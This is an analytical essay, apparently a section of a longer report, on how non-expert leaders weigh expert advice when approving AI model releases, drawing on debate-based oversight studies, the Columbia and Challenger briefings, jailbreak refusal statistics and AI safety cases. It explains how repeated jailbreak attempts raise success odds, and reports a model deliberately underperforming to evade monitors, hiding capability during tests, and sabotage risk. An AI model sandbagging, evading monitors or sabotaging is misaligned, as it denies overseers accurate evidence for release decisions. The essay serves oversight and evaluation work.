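Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and some philosophers think a novice needs less evidence than he asks for. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people have a default right to believe what others tell them, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Goldman replies that this default right cannot help when two experts contradict each other, because the novice cannot believe both. An approver with a single adviser could rely on it. But Burge makes an exception where there are stronger reasons for doubt, and the adviser's dependence on the company might be one.

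John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should presume experts to be independent until they learn otherwise, which would make it reasonable to give more weight to a view that more experts hold. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share an influence, even if they haven't influenced each other. For AI evaluation, it looks safer to presume, as Goldman does, that experts are not fully independent, since evaluators at different companies may use the same benchmarks and have read the same papers.

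*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that novices should not try to settle a technical dispute themselves, since the experts are much better trained. But it argues that assessing the experts' reliability instead will not dependably lead a novice from doubt to a better-justified judgement. If this is right, the novice may do best to stay undecided.

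An approver cannot stay undecided, because someone has to release the model or hold it back. But approvers have powers that Goldman's novices lack. His example is a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record. A chief executive can have someone keep a record for each adviser, pay for another test, or hire a second, independent adviser. The pessimistic argument is strongest against an approver who takes the advice as it arrives and tries to judge the advisers by how they come across.

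Other philosophers argue that experts are advisers rather than authorities, and that their advice is one consideration to weigh with others. This view fits release decisions in one respect, because a biologist can estimate the chance that a model helps a poisoner but has no special standing to say how much risk the public should bear.

### What a single clearance is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the adviser's circumstances. Suppose 10% of candidate models are unacceptably risky, and reviewers flag 80% of the risky models and, by mistake, 10% of the acceptable ones. Now suppose commercial pressure makes the reviewers hold back half their flags, so they flag only 40% of the risky models and 5% of the acceptable ones. For 1,000 candidate models, the results are as follows.

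| | Risky models (100) | Acceptable models (900) | Share of cleared models that are risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound review | 80 flagged, 20 cleared | 90 flagged, 810 cleared | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% |
| Review under pressure | 40 flagged, 60 cleared | 45 flagged, 855 cleared | 60 ÷ 915 = 6.6% |

The risk is 10% before any review. A clearance from the sound review lowers it by about three quarters, and one from the review under pressure lowers it by about a third.

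In both cases the approver sees a document clearing the model, with no trace of any flag the reviewers held back. Checking every flag that does arrive would not reveal that the review had become worse, because 47% of flagged models are truly risky under both the sound review (80 of 170) and the pressured one (40 of 85).

The two reviews do flag models at different rates, 17% for the sound review and 8.5% for the one under pressure. But a company releases few frontier models, and a short record is weak evidence of which kind of review it has. The sound review would clear ten models in a row about 16% of the time, and the review under pressure would do so about 41% of the time.

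A clearance alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were under pressure to give it, but the approver can look into this without technical knowledge. They can ask who decides the reviewers' pay and what happened to the last person who raised a concern. They could also submit a model with a known flaw to see whether the reviewers report it, or bring in a second reviewer who isn't under the same pressure.

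### How people use advice

Psychologists often study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise the first one. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a director puts the chance of serious misuse at 10%, hears 30% from an adviser and settles on 16%, the director has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the adviser's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.3.

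*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested a poor source, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested a good one. Moving about halfway is a sensible default, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than one alone, so people tend to give advice too little weight. Even with the best-sounding advisers, they moved only about halfway, which is too little if the adviser knows far more than they do.

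However, the average can be misleading. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) points out that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from some people ignoring the advice and others adopting it completely.

This discounting doesn't seem to come from ignorance about the adviser. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers also told them how they compared with their adviser. Participants still favoured their own judgement without good reason, and missed on average 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice.

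A chief executive who has already promised a launch date resembles these participants, who had an opinion before the advice came. An approver without an opinion may have the opposite problem and rely too heavily on advice. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on AI advisers from the start and became warier only after seeing them make mistakes. They trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A conversation also influenced them much more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A briefing is a conversation, so it may influence an approver more than a written report with the same conclusion.

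People also prefer confident advisers. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). Participants forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought better of confident advisers than of those who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advice that was itself uncertain, such as a range or a probability. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later ran more studies. In all but one, participants gave an adviser's forecast more weight relative to their own when the adviser included a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

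Evaluators can therefore admit uncertainty about a result without losing their audience, provided they do not sound unsure of themselves. But approvers may mistake confidence for knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) suggests that confidence matters most when arguments are hard to formulate, as they are for many release questions and were for the Challenger question. When a question has a demonstrable answer, somebody who knows it can sometimes persuade others without seeming confident.

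### Hearing one adviser or two

AI safety researchers have tested what happens when non-experts hear a second adviser who opposes the first. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them debate. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, and the same is true of a chief executive with only one recommendation.

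Early results favoured debate over consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, most of them student debaters, argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The judges had not read the stories and saw only short quotations. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In consultancies, advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. When the AI model GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judges.

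*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters and the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single AI consultant and 60% unaided. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone consultant made them less accurate. A persuasive adviser is therefore more dangerous when no one argues the other side.

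Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker AI models and added subjects such as mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser does, the judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

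Studies from 2025 and 2026 used judges who were closer to an approver's position. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the single adviser argued against it.

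In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the adviser is wrong half the time. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, along with an AI adviser that was right on three questions out of four. After questioning the adviser, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference overall but did help on the questions where the adviser was wrong. An approver should care more about those cases than about average accuracy, because releasing a dangerous model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

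*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half started with a false belief about their topic. Reading an AI debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser produced no significant change (51% to 49%). Combining several judges' votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65% accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

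One weakness of debate is that debaters can exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in an ordinary debate may be smaller.

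### From a missing text to a missing skill

The highest scores come from judges who lacked access to a text. Such a judge only needs to see the right passage, and an opposing adviser has a strong incentive to quote it. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Jesse Moore at NASA also lacked facts rather than skill, and a critic with access to the files could have supplied them.

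A director who lacks technical skill has a different problem, because they may find a critic's objection as hard to assess as the claim it attacks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that hiding information from judges is a poor way to simulate a real gap in ability, because people find it easier to spot a contradiction than to make up for knowledge they lack. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study are a better comparison for this director, and they still got about four in ten questions wrong after a debate.

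Executives also differ from the judges in all these studies. They can consult staff and are accountable for the result, but they may also strongly prefer one of the two verdicts. The experimenters knew the right answer to each question, which nobody does when deciding whether to release a model. In the consultancy experiments, advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time. No company instructs its evaluators to do that, so the consultancy figures probably exaggerate the danger of relying on one honest adviser.

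The experiments therefore support having an informed opponent challenge the first adviser mainly when the worry is that the adviser has left something out. Whether someone assigned to object does this as well as someone who really disagrees is a separate question. When the approver lacks skill, an opponent can still help by raising objections that Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that a non-expert can judge them. For example, a director who knows no biology cannot judge whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, but can understand that the testers had only two days, or that nobody with laboratory experience took part, and can order another test.

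## How technical evidence is presented to leaders

Several people shorten the evidence between the test log and the executive summary, usually because the next reader has less time. They tend to cut the uncertainty, the test conditions, the untested cases and the disagreements, because the conclusion still reads well without them. A director can object that the testers had only two days, or that no biologist took part, only if somebody mentions it in the briefing. The records from NASA's Columbia disaster are detailed enough to trace how evidence was shortened in this way almost hour by hour.

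### How a warning shrank on its way to Columbia's managers

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the flight, engineers analysed the strike and managers decided it was not dangerous. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas burned through the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

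According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers used a program called Crater far outside its tested range. Crater estimates how deeply debris will cut into a shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier engineers had calibrated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team estimated the piece that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large, though the investigators later estimated it at 400 times.

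The Crater program predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves, but the engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. They concluded that the foam had not reached the shuttle's skin. Nobody had checked whether Crater also overestimated damage from a piece of foam the size of a large picnic cooler. A similar program covered the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, where the fatal hole was. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The program's designers had tested it with ice, so the engineers reasoned that foam, being lighter, would do less harm.

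At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering support during flights. The presenters stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been used on anything so big. Their slides were less clear. One was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This sounds as if the wing had a safety margin, but it referred to the choice of model. The last line of the slide compared the foam's volume, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in tests.

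Edward Tufte of Yale, a specialist in presenting information, analysed this slide, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed his comments. The engineers had spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullets. They had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard. Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

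An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the evaluation room, summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He had no slides and about three minutes to cover a 40-minute briefing. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said that one case was unfinished, but he led with the conclusion that the foam had probably not caused a burn-through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he agreed. Nobody asked a technical question. Ham repeated the result for some participants on the telephone who could not hear, but she left out the uncertainty, and the official minutes do not mention the foam.

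### The photographs nobody took

The engineers knew that the US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and pictures of the wing might have settled where the foam had hit. Staff at NASA and its contractors made three separate requests for pictures. Bob Page, whose group had found the strike on film, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin at Johnson Space Center. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team analysing the strike, emailed his own managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" outside agencies for help.

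Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began preparing to take pictures. When Ham heard about this on 22 January, she asked several senior managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none of them did. She did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

The team then learned that it would have to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. When investigators later asked its members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To get the pictures, the team now had to show that the damage was serious, but it wanted the pictures to find that out. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. The team also considered adding a slide about the pictures to its briefing on 24 January, but dropped the idea. The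 people at Ham's meeting therefore heard the team's conclusion but not that the team wanted better evidence for it.

### How far the slides were to blame

NASA officials repeatedly gave the Columbia Accident Investigation Board slides when its investigators had expected technical reports. The Board criticised this "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". It argued that condensing an engineering analysis to fit on a slide loses information and can easily misrepresent which parts matter most.

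A better slide might not have saved Columbia, however. McCormack did not show this one at Ham's meeting. On the evening before the briefing, a flight director had told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". When a manager asked several of the engineers on 27 January, all agreed with the official conclusion that the strike did not endanger the flight, though most still wanted the pictures. The investigators, who had tapes of the management meetings, thought that Ham was rushing towards a conclusion she already held.

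A technical paper would have helped in a more limited way, because the engineers would have had to explain in full sentences why they trusted a program at 1,920 cubic inches when it had been tested only up to 3. A sceptical reader could then have checked the explanation, or sent it to the more experienced Crater users at Boeing's office in California, whom nobody consulted. The Mission Management Team did not ask for one.

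### The argument over the Challenger charts

Tufte had earlier made a stronger claim about Challenger. On the night before that launch, Thiokol's engineers supported their case for delay with 13 charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte pointed out that no chart compared O-ring damage with temperature across all the earlier flights, and that the engineers gave temperatures for only two of them, one cold (53°F) and one warm (75°F). Hot gas had got past a seal on both, so the warm flight seemed to refute the link between cold and damage. Tufte drew the missing graph, which showed more damage at lower temperatures and a forecast for Challenger far colder than any earlier flight. If the engineers had shown it, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Some readers were persuaded. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* claimed that this one slide would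 certainly have saved the crew.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn the graph. Roger Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received none of it. He and his fellow engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. The calculation was not simple, because rubber inside a rocket warms and cools more slowly than the air. On the colder of the two flights, the air was 64°F at launch but the O-rings were 53°F.

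They also objected to what Tufte had plotted. His vertical axis is a damage score that adds up erosion, heating and blow-by (hot gas escaping past a seal). The engineers feared blow-by most, because a seal that does not close at all can fail much faster than one that closes and then erodes. On the cold flight they had found jet-black grease along 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. On the warm flight the stain was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. They thought the warm flight fitted a pattern in which colder seals leaked more, so they did not count it as a refutation. They also objected that Tufte's horizontal axis mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures.

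Boisjoly's side has the better argument about blame, even though he was defending his own conduct, because Tufte faulted the engineers for not using data they had requested and never received. Tufte was right, though, that the comparison should have included the undamaged flights, and NASA could have supplied their temperatures.

Statisticians later worked out what the full data would have supported. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to the best-known analysis, which Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published in 1989. They used a method called logistic regression, which here assumes that the chance p of heat damage to an O-ring varies with temperature as follows:

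log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

The statisticians fitted the model's parameters, a and b, to data from 23 earlier launches, then estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints at at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The 31°F figure is extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, so it is much less certain than it looks. Even so, it would be hard for anyone to call a risk of about one in eight acceptable.

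Cherry adds that the misleading chart of damaged flights, which seemed to show no effect of temperature, depended heavily on one point. If the 75°F flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two, people might have read the chart correctly. An approver who sees a chart with only seven points can ask whether changing one of them would change the conclusion.

Weeks before the launch, experts had also disagreed about the chance of a booster failure. A federal safety panel had put it at 1 in 1,000, while NASA officials used 1 in 100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. The panel raised the difference with NASA but could not reconcile the two estimates. A leader who hears only one such estimate would not know that other experts disagree by a factor of 100.

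### Words, numbers and pictures

Technical staff often describe risks to leaders in words such as "unlikely" or "minimal", which people interpret very differently. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

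Numbers reduce this confusion but don't end it. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told 120 patients taking statins about two side effects, using either the standard European wording or figures. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, while those who read 2.5% put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18% among patients who read "rare" and 2% among those who read 0.04%. OpenAI's standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an approver should ask someone to put phrases like that into numbers.

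Percentages are easy to misread when one depends on another. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations with a model is malicious, and that a monitor flags 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. Only about 4% of flagged conversations are then malicious, though many people would guess that most are. The calculation is easier to follow in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are malicious and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 90 of the 2,088 flagged conversations are malicious.

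Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time when the information was given in percentages and 46% of the time when it was given in natural frequencies, which are counts such as "10 out of 1,000 people". Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 articles on the effect and found a smaller benefit, with correct answers rising from about 4% to 24%. Because about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, whoever writes a briefing should do the arithmetic for the reader.

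The way results are displayed can affect decisions much like the one to release a model. Linda Elting and colleagues (1999) asked 34 doctors who ran clinical trials to judge from interim results whether to stop a trial. The doctors decided correctly 82% of the time when they saw an icon for each patient, 68% with tables, and less often with pie charts and bar graphs. They also did better with tables of treatment failures than with tables of successes. The study was small, and a clinical trial has a statistical stopping rule that a model release lacks. But it is easy to report a model's failures instead of its successes, since "refused 91.5%" and "failed to refuse 8.5%" are the same result.

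### Slides, memos, standard pages and intelligence rules

Slides work well for showing a photograph or a graph to a room, but less well for presenting an argument, because bullet points let the author leave out how one statement supports the next. A memo makes those gaps easier to notice. At Amazon, Jeff Bezos replaced slides in senior meetings with memos of up to six pages, which everyone reads in silence before the discussion. This ensures that people have read the evidence, but there is little experimental proof that memos lead to better decisions, and a writer can bury a warning in a memo as easily as on a slide.

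A standard one-page summary makes missing answers easy to see. The best evidence for it comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) tested a "drug facts box", a table with the same entries for every drug, including how many people out of 100 it helped and harmed. Of the people who saw boxes for two heartburn drugs, 68% chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text from advertisements. A fixed form works less well when the main problem is new. A form for foam strikes written before the Columbia accident might have had an entry for the damage predicted by the Crater model, but none for how the foam's size compared with the pieces used to test the model.

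Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules for how US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. It assigns a percentage range to each expression of likelihood, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. It defines confidence separately, as a judgement about the quality of the evidence, and forbids analysts to state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts must also describe their sources, distinguish assumptions from information and consider alternatives.

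The distinction suits model evaluations well. A biologist might think it very unlikely that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but have low confidence because the tests lasted only two days. If the biologist says only "we have low concern", the approver cannot tell a well-tested model from a barely tested one. The directive's scale is less suitable. Its lowest band is 1–5%, so it has no term for a 1 in 100,000 chance, which for a catastrophe is very different from a 1 in 100 chance.

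### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Sol therefore failed to refuse 41% of requests, nearly five times Astra's 8.5%.

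This is a real improvement, but attackers can try again. If r is the refusal rate and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of getting past refusal at least once in n attempts is:

1 − rⁿ

For Astra, ten attempts give 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%.

| Attempts | Astra (refuses 91.5%) | Sol (refuses 59%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83% | over 99.9% |

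Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, which is probably false here. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, sending it ten times leaves the chance of success at 8.5%. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, which could push the chance above 59%. Once somebody finds a prompt that works, other people can copy it and succeed on their first try. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk, so a series of suspicious requests may make later ones less likely to succeed.

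The choice of prompts also affects the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests for which attacker models wrote prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI warns that the earlier models' low scores are therefore expected and do not represent ordinary use. As a check, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. It is unclear whether the 91.5% comes from the same set. If it does, part of Astra's lead over Sol reflects the choice of prompts.

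The system card also describes a test that better suits the approver's question. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts its approach to the answers. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures the effect of repeated attempts directly, without assuming that the attempts are independent. OpenAI found that Astra did better on this test than earlier models. An approver who can see only one number should ask for the result of this test at a realistic number of attempts.

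Even that test covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for cyber abuse, monitoring across conversations, later detection of misuse, and limits on who can use Astra for advanced cyber work. If these layers stopped 90% of the harmful requests that got past refusal (an invented figure), the chance of success would fall to 0.85% per attempt and about 8% over ten. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If a disguise that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers, the chance over ten attempts could be much closer to 59%. Finding the actual figure would require testing all the safeguards together.

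The seven-point safety summary that OpenAI published at release omits the refusal rate. It uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times, twice as often as the Columbia slide. OpenAI did put one bad result in a heading, which says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. In tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An approver needs to know this before deciding. OpenAI wrote both documents for the public, and its chief executive may have seen better ones.

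### A briefing page for the approver

The page below covers only the cyber risk. Some entries use OpenAI's published figures, and the others describe what its evaluators would have to fill in.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release Astra to the public, with advanced cyber work open at first only to a small group of testers. The alternatives are to restrict access further or to wait for more tests. |
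| Main finding | Refusals alone will not stop a persistent attacker. The case for release depends on the other safeguards. |
| Result | For every 1,000 jailbreak requests in our tests, Astra failed to refuse 85. The previous model failed to refuse 410. |
| Repeated attempts | Ten independent attempts would get past refusal about 59% of the time. The true figure could be lower if the model responds consistently, or higher if attackers learn. Give the measured result next to this estimate. |
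| Test conditions | The prompts were deliberately hostile, so these rates do not describe ordinary users. State who wrote the prompts, how many there were, how long testers had and which safeguards were switched off. |
| Not tested | List the gaps, such as skilled people attacking all the safeguards at once, or attacks in other languages. |
| Likelihood | The chance, as a range, that someone gets serious help with a cyberattack past every safeguard in the first six months. |
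| Confidence | High that refusals alone are not enough. For the likelihood, state the level and what it rests on. |
| Disagreement | Name each specialist who would decide differently, and give the reason in that person's own words. |
| Further evidence | The test that would reduce the uncertainty most, and how many days it would take. |

The likelihood is the hardest entry to fill in. Whoever approves the release is acting on some estimate of it anyway, and a written range gives other people something to dispute, even if evaluators object that any range would be a guess. The last entry would have mattered most for Columbia, because it would have shown Ham the request for photographs and its cost.

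One page cannot hold all the evidence, so the full technical report should go with it, and the people who ran the tests should check the wording before the approver reads it. Rocha did something similar for Columbia, but too late. Two days after Ham's meeting, he wrote to McCormack that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was finished, when one serious case was still open. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting, on 27 January. By then the engineers had finished the last case with Crater, and he could tell Ham that it had not changed the conclusion.

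## Safety cases: written arguments that a model is safe enough

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning that leads from a model's test results to the conclusion that it is safe enough. A one-page briefing gives an approver only the conclusion and the main doubts. Engineers in several dangerous industries have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write them too.

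### The parts of a safety case

The top claim of a safety case is that a particular model is safe enough for a stated use and period. Sub-claims are smaller statements that together would make the top claim true. The argument is the reasoning that connects each piece of evidence to its sub-claim, and the sub-claims to the top claim. Assumptions are statements the authors rely on without proving. Safety engineers call a reason the argument might fail a "defeater", and a good case lists the known defeaters with an answer to each.

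Suppose a company wants to release a model, M, but worries that it could help people without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. A very small safety case for M might look like this.

| Part of the case | What a non-expert can ask | What needs a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top claim:** for six months after release, M will not significantly help untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. | What counts as significant? Why six months, and why only untrained people? | Whether people with some training are the greater danger |
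| **Argument:** if A, B and C are all true, the top claim follows. | Could all three be true and M still be dangerous? | Whether there are routes to a pathogen that the argument ignores |
| **Sub-claim A:** the tests cover the steps untrained people find hardest. *Evidence:* a list by three virologists. | Who chose the virologists, and did any of them disagree? | Whether these really are the hardest steps |
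| **Sub-claim B:** untrained people did no better on the tests with M than with a search engine. *Evidence:* a trial with 60 volunteers. | How long did the volunteers have? Who ran the trial? | Whether 60 people were enough to reveal a dangerous difference |
| **Sub-claim C:** nobody will get more help from M than the testers did. *Evidence:* four weeks of attempts by the testers. | Did outsiders get more out of the last model than our testers had? | Whether the testers prompted M well and gave it the right tools |
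| **Assumption:** M will not change after release. | Do we plan any updates, and who would reopen the case? | How big a change would make the tests out of date |
| **Defeater:** M may have recognised the tests and held back. | Has anyone answered this, and who? | Whether the answer is convincing |

The questions in the middle column are about scope, people and time, so a director could ask all of them without knowing any biology. Some could be decisive. For example, if outsiders got far more capability out of the previous model than the company's testers had, sub-claim C is doubtful. But the director can't learn from these questions whether the virologists listed the right steps.

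### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and required operators to justify the safety of their plants in writing. The method reached the offshore oil industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each platform's operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the government made this compulsory in 1992. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. An operator who has to argue that a particular platform is safe must look for the dangers on it, including any that the rule-writers didn't think of. The British armed forces adopted safety cases in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

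Several groups proposed safety cases for AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments a developer might make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems vouch for it. In August, Geoffrey Irving described the UK AI Safety Institute's work on safety cases. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues set out how companies and governments might use them.

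Google DeepMind (2025) then made general release depend on an approved safety case for any model at a critical capability level, the company's term for its main capability thresholds. The safety case has a smaller role in the current rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable, based on a risk assessment that the safety case supplements. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The risk assessment may also factor in what rival models can already do. A finding of "acceptable" can therefore mean that a release would add little to an existing danger, which is a weaker claim than that the model is safe.

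Models below the critical levels need no safety case. The framework now places the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers at a lower, "tracked" level, and reaching it triggers periodic risk assessments instead. The company may still write something similar to a safety case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its latest models, includes about ten pages on the risk of losing control of the model, with a separate heading for "Key assumptions".

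Anthropic prefers the term "risk report". Samuel Bowman, a researcher there, thinks "safety case" implies a rigour, built on decades of failure statistics, that AI safety has not reached. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote its first such report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. The team had planned three independent arguments: that the model was not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, that it had no intention of doing any, and that the company would catch it in time. Each proved too weak. Without monitoring, the model was already capable of "quite scary things". The team could not rule out rare lapses in its behaviour, and no developer had all the monitoring that the third argument required.

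The team instead listed nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, gathered a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's defences, and argued that the risk from each pathway was low. The report ran to 60 pages and took six months, most of which the team spent asking hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. Anthropic had released the model in May 2025 and published the report that autumn, so the finished report can't have informed the decision to release. Bowman expected later reports to be quicker, and Anthropic has promised one for every model that advances the frontier.

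### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
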